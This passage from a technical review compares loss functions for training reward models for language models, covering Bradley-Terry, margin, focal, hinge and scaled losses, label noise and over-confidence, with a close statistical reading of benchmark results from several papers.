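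The Chat result for margin mean squared error is stronger evidence than its average. That model ranks 20 fewer Chat pairs correctly than the Bradley-Terry model, which gets only 15 wrong. The standard error of this difference is largest if the margin model gets all 15 of those right and 35 others wrong. Even then it is √50, or about 7, so the difference is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The choice of test pairs is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

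### One result per loss, with unknown settings

Those calculations cover only the test pairs. Training is also random because the layer that outputs the score starts from random weights, so a second run with the same loss would give a slightly different model. Liu and colleagues report one result per loss and no repeats with other random seeds.

In a later paper, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues say that a gain of 0.1 points may be within the randomness of training. They also trained reward models on three comparable subsets of data and found final scores up to 0.6 points apart. Those scores are averages over other benchmarks, and the data differed as well as the random seed, so 0.6 is only a loose guide to the variation in the loss-function comparison. But it is larger than the difference between Bradley-Terry and any of the four closest alternatives.

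A temperature mostly rescales the scores, so it should barely affect which response scores higher. Yet the temperature model is 1.5 points below Bradley-Terry in Chat and 0.7 above it in Safety. The focal and hinge models differ from Bradley-Terry by similar amounts in those two sections, so margins may not be needed to explain their differences.

It is also unclear how well each alternative was tuned. The paper gives one learning rate for the 27-billion-parameter model, but no values for the hinge margin, the focal parameter γ or the temperature T, and it describes no search for good values. For tempered log, it gives only the sign of t, which is negative. Focal loss turns into Bradley-Terry as γ approaches 0, and so does the temperature loss as T approaches 1, so their nearly identical averages could mean that γ and T were set close to those limits. For hinge loss and margin mean squared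 error, a larger margin requires larger scores, and 1,280 updates at a low learning rate may not be enough to reach them, so a poor result could reflect a badly chosen margin.

The standard Bradley-Terry loss had an advantage in this comparison. Its row in the table reports the model that Liu and colleagues released, and they had built the training set using earlier versions of that model. When the full set of adversarial WildGuardMix pairs hurt general performance, they kept only the pairs that a previous version already ranked correctly. If that version also used the Bradley-Terry loss, as the released models do, the filtering suited that loss, though nobody knows how much this helped.

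### Benchmark prompts in the training data

While Liu and colleagues were preparing the paper, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 prompts in Magpie Ultra, one part of the training set, might overlap with the benchmark. The team suspected that Llama 3.1 405B, which had generated those prompts, had been trained on them. A script that looks for runs of words shared with the benchmark flagged 5,402 prompts in the whole training set. Liu and colleagues removed the flagged pairs from Magpie Ultra, which left about 77,000 pairs and 445 flagged prompts in the training set. They then retrained their two released models with the standard loss.

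After the cleaning, the 27-billion-parameter model's score rose from 93.8 to 94.3 and an 8-billion-parameter model's rose from 92.5 to 93.1, even though removing overlap with a test normally lowers scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflicted with those in RewardBench. They had also added a validation set to decide when to stop training, so the cleaning may not explain the whole gain.

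Cleaning the training data raised the larger model's overall score by 0.5 points, which equals the difference between Bradley-Terry and hinge loss. Scores on individual sections changed more, with Chat Hard falling by 1.5 points and Reasoning rising by 2.0. On RewardBench 2, where most prompts are new, Malik and colleagues measured a higher score for the original model (75.8) than for the one trained on cleaned data (75.3). A half-point difference on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one of these models is better than another, whether the difference comes from the data or the loss.

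The standard loss may have a small real advantage in Chat. The retrained model scored 96.1 there, close to the original 95.8, while the temperature, hinge and both focal losses scored between 93.9 and 94.3. However, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 1.1 points in Chat after the same cleaning.

Changes to the data had much larger effects than most changes to the loss. Gemma-2-27B scored 88.1 after training on a widely used mixture of 700,000 pairs. It reached 96.3 with a further refined subset of 66,000 Skywork pairs, though Liu and colleagues warn that the higher score could reflect overfitting to RewardBench. All the losses except cross-entropy gave scores within 1.5 points of one another.

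### A larger experiment in which classification won

Cross-entropy came last in the Skywork comparison, but a very similar method did well in a much larger set of experiments. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, by Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-Francois Ton, compares the Bradley-Terry loss with classifiers trained on single responses, as in pointwise cross-entropy. The classifiers generally gave better results across more than 12,000 runs.

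Sun, Shen and Ton trained small reward models. A fixed language model, Gemma 2B, turned each prompt and response into a vector, and they trained only a three-layer network or a set of decision trees to score it. The responses came from six language models answering prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used an existing reward model to simulate human annotators, with mistakes that were more frequent when two responses were close in quality. For testing, they used each trained model to pick the best of 500 responses and measured how much the simulated annotator's score improved. They repeated every setup with five random seeds and kept the same network settings for both methods.

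The result depended on the share of wrong labels, which ranged from 5% to 38% across the experiments. The Bradley-Terry loss performed better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but classification was more robust as wrong labels became more common.

This could reconcile the two experiments. Most Skywork pairs consist of the best and worst of five responses as scored by a single reward model, so probably few of the labels are wrong by that model's standard. The error rate would then be in the range where Bradley-Terry has the advantage. But the contamination episode suggests that some labels conflict with RewardBench, and nobody has measured the error rate of the whole set.

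The mix of prompts may also matter, because pointwise cross-entropy uses the same zero point for every prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton trained on one kind of prompt at a time, while the Skywork set mixes mathematics, code, safety and general advice, where typical quality can differ widely. The section scores fit this explanation. Cross-entropy has the best Safety score of the eight, and in Safety a refusal can often be judged right or wrong without comparing it to another response. In Chat, where the better answer is often better only by comparison, it does worst. But this is a guess from two sections, and the experiments also differ in network size, how much of the network is trained, and the test used.

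Sun, Shen and Ton also varied the difference in quality between the responses in a pair. For each prompt, they ranked ten responses and paired either the middle two or the best and worst. Training on the middle pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model. Pairing responses from different prompts improved on the middle pairs a great deal, but improved on the best-and-worst pairs much less. Wide gaps in true quality helped, partly because annotators make fewer mistakes on such pairs. Choosing pairs with wider quality gaps is different from training the model to produce wider score gaps on the same data.

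### Comparisons since 2024

Later papers have mostly kept the standard loss, without repeating the eight-way test. In 2025 Liu and colleagues compared several reward models built on Gemma-2-27B, some with modified losses, on seven benchmarks. The cleaned first-generation Skywork model had the highest average score, ahead of every variant with a modified loss. They limit this finding to that model family.

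The Skywork model's lead was sometimes tiny and did not hold on every benchmark. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B averaged 71.0 against the Skywork model's 71.2. It was 3.4 points ahead on RM-Bench and 2.8 behind on RewardBench 2. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which uses quantile regression to predict a distribution of scores, was 1.4 points ahead of the Skywork model on RewardBench 2. Such models can differ in training data and design as well as loss, so none of these gaps isolates the effect of the loss.

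RM-Bench shows how misleading such comparisons can be. On its hard part, InternLM2-20B-Reward, which uses the focal loss with penalty, beats the cleaned Skywork model by 62.8% to 42.1%, but on RewardBench the Skywork model leads by 94.3 to 90.2. Neither result isolates the effect of the focal loss, because the two models also have different base models and InternLM2's training set was about 30 times as large.

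The second-generation Skywork models use the same Bradley-Terry loss as the first generation but different data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 26 million curated pairs averages 85.8 over the seven benchmarks, while its predecessor, with the same base model, averages 69.1. This improvement shows that the standard loss was not what limited the first generation's scores. Liu and colleagues did not train a version with a different loss on the larger dataset, so the result does not show that Bradley-Terry is the best loss for it.

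Malik and colleagues trained many reward models for RewardBench 2, varying the base model, the data, the learning rate and the number of training epochs. All the models used the Bradley-Terry loss, so these controlled experiments cannot show whether another loss would do better.

Focal losses are still in use. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, train with a loss that combines a focal factor, a temperature and a weight for preference strength. They set γ between 0.5 and 0.9 and the temperature to 1.2 or 1.3, depending on the base model. Their models outperform simpler designs on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but those designs use the same kind of loss, so the gains come from changes to how the network combines its hidden states into a score. The paper does not report a version trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

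The clearest later result against Bradley-Terry comes from regression, which trains a model to predict ratings of individual responses. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two methods on the same HelpSteer2 responses, using ratings for regression and pairwise preferences for Bradley-Terry. Regression performed much better across many base models, although earlier work with models of about 70 billion parameters had found the two methods roughly equal. The regression in *HelpSteer2* uses squared error, as margin mean squared error does. However, margin mean squared error has the same target gap for every pair, whereas the gap between ratings is small for two similar responses and large where annotators saw a clear difference.

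## Margins set by how strongly a response was preferred

A uniform margin ignores how much better the chosen response is, as did every loss in the Skywork-Reward comparison. Many annotation schemes record preference strength as well as the choice, so a designer can require a wide gap only where annotators saw a large difference. This is more plausible than a uniform margin because the true gap on the Bradley-Terry scale is wider where more people agree.

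### Two margin scales in Llama 2

The best-known version comes from Meta's *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes a family of open language models and the reward models used to train its chat versions. Annotators picked the better of two responses and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". This rating determined the required margin m inside the sigmoid. The team trained versions of its helpfulness reward model with no margin, with small margins, and with margins three times as large.

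| Label | Small m | Large m | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| All pairs | | | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

Both margin scales improved accuracy most on the clearest pairs, by 1.3 and 1.6 points. Tripling the margins accounted for the extra 0.3 points but lowered accuracy on near-ties by 0.7 points, leaving it slightly below the result with no margin.

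Near-ties have a margin of 0 on both scales, so their loss never changed, and the drop must come through the network weights that all pairs share. Suppose the model gives two pairs a gap of 0.2, and annotators were unsure about one and found the other significantly better. The loss gradient on the gap has a size of 0.45 for the unsure pair. For the clear pair, it is 0.69 on the small scale and 0.94 on the large one. At a gap of 3, the clear pair's gradient on the large scale is ten times the unsure pair's (0.50 against 0.05). Large margins therefore shift training towards clear pairs even after the model has learned to rank them. Nobody tested this mechanism directly, but it fits the pattern in the table.

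Touvron and colleagues consider accuracy on pairs of distinct responses the most important for improving the chat model, and annotators also agree more often on these pairs. By that standard, losing 0.7 points on near-ties matters little, since the model barely beats guessing on them anyway.

The average gain, half a point, is small too. The team held out 1,000 pairs from each of the 14 weekly batches of annotations for testing, so the test set has at most 14,000 pairs. Each average therefore has a standard error of at least 0.4 points, although testing the models on the same pairs makes the comparison between them somewhat more precise. The largest gain is on the pairs with the largest margins, which is better evidence of a real effect than the rise in the average.

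Margins also made the test scores more extreme. The scores split into two clusters, and the larger scale made the split more pronounced. Some over-confidence is to be expected. A calibrated model that ranks about 80% of the significantly better pairs correctly should have a typical gap of about 1.4 on them. The larger scale sets a margin of 3 for these pairs. A gap of that size corresponds to a probability of 95%, and the loss gradient there is still half its maximum, so training continues to widen the gap. Touvron and colleagues recommended further work on calibration, because reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO, which they used to train the policy, can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards.

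They also describe their reward models as well calibrated overall, but in a different sense. Reviewers rated single responses on a seven-point scale, and the models' average score rose with the rating. A badly over-confident model could pass this test, because the test requires only that better answers get higher scores on average.

### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

Meta removed the margin from the loss for Llama 3 in 2024. Its developers had seen the margin's benefit shrink as they added preference data, though they gave no figures for this.

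One possible reason is that the two losses are identical for near-ties, which have a margin of 0. As the Llama 2 chat model improved, annotators found it harder to choose between its answers, and the share of near-tie labels rose sharply from batch to batch while the share of strong preferences fell.

More data may also make the strength label redundant. If a network is trained on 100 similar pairs and annotators preferred the same kind of answer in 90 of them, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a score gap of about 2.2, even without strength labels. The labels add most when there are only a few such pairs to learn from. Both explanations are inferences, and Meta's report of shrinking gains is consistent with either.

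### The same ratings as a margin and as a weight

Wang and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of ways to use preference strength. They collected the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, in which three to five annotators for each pair rated from 1 to 3 how strongly they preferred one response to the other. After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training. The base model was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large model for this purpose.

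They trained it separately with the Bradley-Terry loss, with the rating as a required margin, and with the rating as a weight (Scaled Bradley-Terry). They then repeated all three starting from a model they had already trained by regression to predict helpfulness ratings. The scores are from RewardBench.

| Starting model | Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
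| Language model | Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Language model | Required margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Language model | Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression model | Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression model | Required margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression model | Scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

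The required margin ties with the standard loss from the first starting point and leads it by 0.3 points from the second. The scaled loss leads the standard loss by 1.2 and 1.0 points. If the models had been tested on separate pairs, the standard error of such a difference would be about 0.8 points, so each lead is suggestive but not decisive. The order is the same from both starting points, which adds support, but both comparisons use the same training pairs and benchmark.

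The regression model scored 93.0 before any pairwise training. Only the scaled loss improved on that. The margin loss left it unchanged, and the standard loss lowered it slightly.

Wang and colleagues attribute the margin's weak results to the high loss it gives some correctly ranked pairs. The section scores neither confirm this nor rule it out. From the first starting point, the margin model scores 3.1 points lower than the standard loss in Reasoning and 1.8 lower in Chat Hard, but 4.1 higher in Safety. From the second, it scores higher in three of the four sections. A direct test would track which pairs the model stops ranking correctly during training.

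For each loss, the team tried three learning rates, evaluated up to four checkpoints per run on RewardBench, and reported the best, which adds some noise to the results. Every loss had the same chance to benefit from a lucky checkpoint. But from the first starting point, the standard loss did best at the highest learning rate tried, so a higher one might have improved it further.

Cleaning the ratings mattered about as much as changing the loss. The annotators' raw ratings agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The team kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, then dropped pairs where those three differed by more than two points or where the average rounded to zero. This raised agreement to 0.88. When they put the high-disagreement pairs back, the best scaled model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the ratings instead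 of the closest three lowered it to 92.3.

They also tried the three losses in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policies scored 52.8 with the standard loss, 52.6 with the margin and 52.9 with the weight. Each score is uncertain by about 2.7 points either way, so this experiment shows no difference between the losses.

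Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) nevertheless used the scaled loss for the follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, citing the 2024 result. They collected about 40,000 comparisons and trained 70-billion-parameter reward models. A model trained on the English part scored 79.9% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, while one trained on the multilingual part scored 82.4% and 69.4%. The best earlier reward models had scored about 70% and 64%.

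These gains are not evidence for the scaled loss, because the data and the base model also changed. With the loss fixed, switching the subset from code comparisons to multilingual ones raised the RM-Bench score from 73.5% to 82.4%. The evidence for using the weight instead of the margin still comes from fewer than 7,000 pairs, and the Llama 3 results suggest that an advantage found on a small dataset may not last.

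### Ratings from GPT-4 and margins from the batch

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, used GPT-4 to rate preference strength for part of HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4 sorted the pairs into four levels much like Meta's. A reward model trained with these levels as margins reached 61.68% accuracy on the HH test set, up from 60.77% without them. On the pairs GPT-4 had labelled, accuracy rose from 64.26% to 65.56%.

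The paper does not name the base model in this experiment, but it was a weak one. Llama-7B-chat, trained with the standard loss, reached 71.68% on the same test set, so using a better base model raised accuracy about twelve times as much as adding the margin did.

Qin and colleagues also observed that GPT-4's ratings spread across all four levels, while the score gaps of ordinary reward models cluster near zero. They interpreted the clustering as a lack of confidence and argued that margins should correct it. But small gaps are appropriate for a model with 61% accuracy, because calibrated confidence at that accuracy corresponds to a gap of about 0.45.

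Their second method needs no ratings. It uses the average score gap in the current batch as the margin, but only for pairs whose own gap is below that average. The other pairs keep the standard loss. In a batch of the four imaginary pairs used earlier, with gaps of 5, 3, 0.2 and −3, the average is 1.3 and the pushes become 0.007, 0.047, 0.750 and 0.987. Only the nearly tied pair gets a much stronger push than under the standard loss. The push on the two well-ranked pairs stays the same, whereas a uniform margin would increase it. If the method succeeds, that is therefore evidence for pushing harder on difficult pairs rather than for widening every gap.

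It raised accuracy in all 30 comparisons when Qin and colleagues trained five base models on each of six datasets. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Base model | Gain on HH | Average gain on the other five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 6.31 | 1.20 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-chat | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.31 | 1.26 |
| Llama-7B-chat | 0.27 | 0.47 |

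Many of these gains are too small to mean much individually. The test set for OASST1, one of the six datasets, has only 952 pairs, which gives a standard error of well over a point. But all thirty comparisons showed a gain, which is hard to attribute to chance even allowing for the overlap between test sets.

Qin and colleagues warn that the benefit may level off in larger models, citing the contrast between the 410-million- and 7-billion-parameter models. That contrast depends heavily on a single result. Without HH, the 2.8-billion-parameter model gains the most, and gains don't decline steadily with size. The two models that gain least had already been tuned for chat, which could matter as much as size.

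A poor baseline may also explain part of the 6.31-point gain. With the standard loss, Pythia-410M scored 8.7 points below Pythia-1.4B on HH, but only 1.3 to 4.4 points below it on the other datasets. All the models trained for one pass at the same learning rate, which may have been too low for the smallest model on HH. A margin increases the gradient on difficult pairs, which could have compensated for a low learning rate.

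### Adaptive margins from the model's own outputs

Two methods from 2025 calculate a margin for each pair from the reward model's current state. APLOT, the method by Li and colleagues that favours hard pairs, starts from a cost for each chosen response and each rejected response in the same batch:

C = γ × similarity + (1 − γ) × (1 − σ(gap))

where similarity is the cosine similarity of the two hidden states, gap is the difference between the two scores, and γ is usually 0.5. A similarity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.2 give a cost of 0.68, while a similarity of 0.5 and a gap of 3 give 0.27. An optimal transport algorithm then finds the cheapest way to match the batch's chosen responses with its rejected ones. The margin for a chosen response is the sum of its costs, weighted by how strongly the algorithm matches it with each rejected response.

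The costs never exceed 1, so the margins should be no larger than Meta's small scale. Taken literally, the printed formulas make them far smaller, because each response in a batch of N pairs has a weight of 1/N, which caps its margin at 1/N. A simpler variant, PointMargin, adds up all N costs without dividing, so its margins could be as large as N. Li and colleagues report that both variants reached higher validation accuracy than the baselines with less training, so either the code rescales the margins or their size matters much less than the theory suggests.

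In the main experiment, Li and colleagues used APLOT to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 pairs. The model scored 74.1 on RewardBench, although its four section scores average 73.2. A model trained with the standard loss scored 64.5, and one trained with a uniform margin of 1 scored 66.1. Most of APLOT's gain over the standard loss came in Safety, where the score rose from 59.9 to 80.8. The uniform margin raised the Reasoning score by 7.9 points over the standard loss but lowered the Safety score by 3.1. The comparison scores come from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

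A closer comparison uses Llama-3.1-8B and the Skywork preference data. APLOT scored 92.1 on RewardBench, against 92.5 for Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained with the standard loss. On RM-Bench, APLOT scored higher, 71.7 to 70.1. Applying APLOT to the finished Skywork model raised its RewardBench score to 94.4, but this involved extra training, and the paper doesn't report results for a model given the same extra training with the standard loss.

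Li and colleagues also tested resistance to wrong labels by corrupting 20% of the labels in a set of 20,000 Skywork pairs. Average accuracy over three test sets was 72.4% with the standard loss, 74.0% with the uniform margin and 76.2% with APLOT. Most of APLOT's advantage over the standard loss came from HHH Alignment, a small test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where accuracy rose from 72.9% to 81.8%. Those percentages match whole numbers out of 192, so the gain is 17 pairs. On the test set most like ordinary preference data, APLOT led by 0.3 points.

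APLOT also did well at choosing among a policy's answers to a prompt. The quality of its choices kept rising as the number of answers grew to 405, while it levelled off or declined for several other reward models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model judged the quality. Li and colleagues had trained the competing models on part of the same data as the judge, so the judge may have shared some of their errors and failed to detect them.

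Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, developed their act-adaptive margin for chatbots that play fictional characters. Their reward model keeps the part of the network that predicts text, and the margin is

m = (language-model loss on the rejected response) − (language-model loss on the chosen response)

This loss is low for text to which the network assigns a high probability. The margin is therefore positive when the network assigns the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and negative when it assigns a lower one. A positive margin increases the push and a negative margin reduces it. At a gap of 0.2, for example, the push is 0.69 with a margin of 1 and 0.23 with a margin of −1. The method reduces the influence of pairs whose labels may be wrong, judging by the network's probabilities.

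The printed formula sums the loss over all the words in a response, so a rejected response could get a large margin just because it is long. Averaging over the words would avoid this.

Fang and colleagues report a 13-point improvement over the Bradley-Terry loss on role-playing comparisons, but this figure combines three changes. Averaged over two reward models, one for consistency with a character's background and one for attractiveness, the results were:

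| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.8% |
| Adaptive margin | 63.3% |
| Adaptive margin and text-prediction training | 67.5% |
| Both, plus additional automatically labelled data | 68.8% |

The margin alone therefore accounts for 7.5 of the 13 points. That is still a large gain, but the Bradley-Terry baseline had learned very little from fewer than 5,000 pairs per model. It scored 51% and 52%, close to chance, on characters missing from the training data.

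The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the cleaned Skywork data, a more ordinary task with a much stronger baseline. The model scored 87.4 on RewardBench with the standard loss, 88.2 with margins assigned by GPT-4o, and 90.5 with the act-adaptive margin. More than half of the adaptive margin's gain came from Reasoning, where the score rose from 88.0 to 94.8. If this model also had the text-prediction training used in the role-playing experiments, some of the improvement may come from that training.

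Across JudgeBench's four sections, the adaptive margin averaged 68.1%, against 66.8% for the standard loss and 66.2% for GPT-4o's margins. The section scores imply that, compared with the standard model, the adaptive model ranked only eight more of the 350 pairs correctly, and the model with GPT-4o's margins ranked one more correctly despite its lower average.

### Strength information, data, noise and tuning

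The methods that report gains differ on which pairs need a large margin. Llama 2 gives larger margins to pairs where people clearly preferred one response. APLOT gives them to pairs that the reward model barely separates, and ChARM to pairs where the network already assigns a higher probability to the chosen response. These rules would often give the same pair very different margins, so finding the right pairs is unlikely to explain all the gains. Weak baselines and other changes to training probably explain some of them.

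It is also unclear how much the strength information itself contributes. One test would be to keep the same margins but shuffle them among the pairs. If accuracy did not fall, the benefit would come from pushing scores further apart, not from knowing which preferences were strong. None of the comparisons above includes this control. The Llama 2 results fit both explanations, because pushing scores further apart on one group of pairs would tend to raise accuracy on that group even if the ratings contained no other useful information. GPT-4o's ratings provide some evidence that strength matters little at this scale, since they raised the RewardBench score by less than a point.

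The only direct report on data volume is Meta's observation that the benefit shrank as data grew. Comparisons across papers give mixed evidence. The act-adaptive margin had its largest effect with fewer than 5,000 pairs, and APLOT did better against its baselines with 40,000 pairs than with the full Skywork set of about 80,000. But Wang and colleagues had fewer than 7,000 pairs, and their margin brought almost no improvement. Their 70-billion-parameter base model may already have been able to rank most benchmark pairs correctly, leaving little room for improvement. This is a guess, because nobody has varied the amount of data and the size of the model together.

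Experiments on noise have mostly tested errors in which response was labeled the winner. Li and colleagues corrupted those labels, while HelpSteer2-Preference filtered out disagreements about both direction and strength. The closest test of strength ratings alone replaced direct comparisons with the difference between the two responses' separate helpfulness ratings. The model trained with the scaled loss then scored 92.9 instead of 93.7. The two measures of strength correlate at 0.90, so even a modest change in how annotators express strength may matter. However, the replacement also changed which pairs were available and which response won in some of them.

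Researchers have done little to tune the size of the margins. Wang and colleagues used margins of 1, 2 and 3, the same as Meta's large scale, and did not report results for smaller ones. In Llama 2, the small scale kept most of the gain on clear pairs without the loss on near-ties. The poor result for margins of up to 3 therefore does not rule out that margins of up to 1 would have beaten the standard loss, or even the scaled one, on the same data.

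## Over-confidence from hard labels and noisy preferences

A required margin widens the score gap regardless of how many people agree with the label. One explanation for the weak results is that the margin worsens the over-confidence that hard labels already cause under the standard loss. A hard label records only which response won. Most preference datasets have one such label per pair, so they don't record how contested each choice was.

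### One vote and an infinite gap

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the correct gap between their scores is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If a single annotator compares the two and picks A, the gradient of the loss at that gap still has magnitude 0.30 and pushes the gap wider. The gradient never reaches zero, so no finite gap maximises the likelihood. There is a 30% chance that the annotator picks B instead, in which case training pushes the gap towards minus infinity.

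Collecting a few more votes only partly solves this. Three annotators all agree 37% of the time, and the best-fitting gap is then infinite again. When they split two to one, the gap is log 2 ≈ 0.69 in favour of the response with more votes. With ten annotators, the chance that they all agree drops to 3%.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how one rare comparison can make a learned ranking wrong. Their example has three responses with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. The 1,000 comparisons give an accurate estimate of the gap between the first two responses. The single comparison favours the third response with probability 0.27, and whichever response wins, the estimated gap between the first and third is infinite. If the third wins, it gets the highest score of all,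 and a policy that maximises the score produces it. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-response problem in which this kind of failure has a probability of at least 9%. The loss on new comparisons can then be arbitrarily high.

Liu, Pan and colleagues treat a hard label as one random draw from the population's preference, which makes it noisy but unbiased. They prove that hard and soft labels give the same expected loss if the soft labels are right on average. Soft labels have the advantage in finite datasets because they vary less from sample to sample.

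If a network pools the labels of many similar pairs, the score gap can settle near 0.85 even though every label is hard. The gap could grow without limit only if the network is flexible enough to fit individual labels, as large language models are.

### How a required margin changes the pull

Even in a flexible network, the gap grows slowly once it is wide, because the push shrinks. Suppose a pair's gap starts at 0 and grows at a speed proportional to the push. Under the standard loss, going from 3 to 6 takes about 17 times as long as going from 0 to 3, so stopping after a pass or two keeps most gaps moderate. Requiring a margin of 3 inside the sigmoid removes much of this slowing. The same training that widens the gap to 3 under the standard loss widens it to 5.8 with the margin, and the model's confidence is 99.7% instead of 95%. Pooling labels does not correct this, because the margin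 makes the gap that minimizes the loss too wide however many labels there are.

A margin's effect on a wrong label depends on whether the model has already fitted that label. While the model still ranks the mislabelled pair correctly by a wide gap, the label's push is already close to its maximum, so the margin barely changes it. Once the model has fitted the label and ranks the pair wrongly by 1 point, the standard push falls to 0.27, but the push with the margin is still 0.88, so the margin makes the memorised mistake larger.

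A margin has the opposite effect where the network pools similar pairs, because it gives the correct labels more weight relative to a wrong one. This may be why a uniform margin did slightly better than the standard loss when Li and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels.

### The missing step from confidence to accuracy

Over-confidence cannot lower pairwise accuracy if it only stretches all the gaps by the same factor. It can lower accuracy only if it changes what the network learns.

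Over-confidence could make a reward model rank responses wrongly by stretching some scores more than others. Suppose a correct answer should score 2 points more than a wrong one, and a polite closing phrase should add half a point. Annotators sometimes disagree about correctness, which keeps its estimated value near 2. If the phrase appears in only five training pairs, always in the chosen response, no pair limits its estimated value, which can grow to 3. A wrong answer with the phrase then outscores a correct answer without it.

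The network could also memorise wrong labels, or spend its training on pairs it already ranks correctly. Either would make it rank new responses less accurately.

Over-confidence does not explain the Skywork comparison very well. Even on a pair with a single hard label, hinge loss and margin mean squared error both reach their minimum at a finite gap, while the standard loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Yet neither beat the standard loss. Over-confidence more plausibly explains trouble with a required margin inside the sigmoid, which the Skywork comparison did not include.

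### Training on the clearest preferences

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed experiments on label noise and margins in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They used HH, Anthropic's set of about 170,000 comparisons, and reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Because the dataset has no strength ratings, they trained ten models on the same pairs in different orders and averaged the ten score gaps for each pair to estimate preference strength.

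For about a quarter of the training pairs this average was negative, meaning that the models on average preferred the rejected response even though they had trained on the opposite label. To check the estimates, the team asked GPT-4 to relabel the validation pairs, in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 95.6% of the pairs in the group with the highest averages, 54.4% in the group near zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest.

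They then split the training set into tenths by estimated strength and trained a new model on each. The models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than random guessing, but flipping the labels made that data useful. The models trained on the next two tenths were about 50% accurate. The other six tenths all worked, but the strongest did not produce the best model, although its labels were probably the most reliable.

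On that strongest tenth, the training loss quickly fell towards zero while the validation loss rose. Wang, Zheng and colleagues think the models were learning surface patterns that separate easy pairs. Adding an adaptive margin equal to the estimated strength helped only slightly, they suggest because the gaps on these pairs were already large. Soft labels helped more, by keeping the training loss from falling too fast. Using both worked best.

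A rising validation loss is weak evidence by itself, since scaling up the scores can raise it without changing any ranking. The better performance with soft labels is more informative, because it suggests that limiting the gap changed what the models learned. However, a training set of only the clearest preferences is close to the one-sided case, where hard labels should do the most harm. On nearly tied pairs, by contrast, the margin helped slightly and soft labels had almost no effect.

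The team also trained on the full dataset with the standard loss, the adaptive margin, and three methods that corrected or softened suspect labels. With the standard loss and with the margin alone, performance on the original validation set peaked at about 4,500 steps, near the end of the first pass through the data at 32 pairs per step, and then declined. Performance with these two methods also fluctuated considerably on two cleaner validation sets, one with GPT-4's labels and one with only the pairs where GPT-4 and the annotators agreed. The other three methods were stable on all three validation sets.

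It is surprising that the adaptive margin did not protect the model from wrong labels. One mislabelled pair had an estimated strength of −5.86, and a margin of −5.86 would reduce the size of its gradient at a score gap of 0 from 0.5 to 0.003. An adaptive margin should therefore remove almost all the effect of such labels. It is hard to tell why it did not, because the exact form of the loss is uncertain. The printed formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would not affect the gradient.

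Wang, Zheng and colleagues still concluded that the adaptive margin "almost always benefits" preference data. Their experiments are evidence that margins do not correct label noise, but not that they caused it.

They also plotted the predicted probabilities during training, and by about 10,000 steps most were close to 0 or 1. That is severe over-confidence for a dataset on which Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers agreed only about 63% of the time. When the team flipped the 10% of labels that looked most suspect, the probabilities reached the extremes sooner, at about 5,000 steps, yet validation performance improved. Cleaner labels made the model both more accurate and more confident, so memorising wrong labels seems to have hurt it more than over-confidence did.

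### Memorising the easy pairs

If wide gaps waste training on easy pairs, those pairs should show signs of memorisation. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested this on two sets of human preferences, PRISM (57,900 pairs) and Community Alignment (137,000 pairs). For each set, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that every pair was used to train 20 models and was new to the other five. They measured memorisation of a pair as the average probability that the 20 models gave to the recorded preference minus the average that the other five gave.

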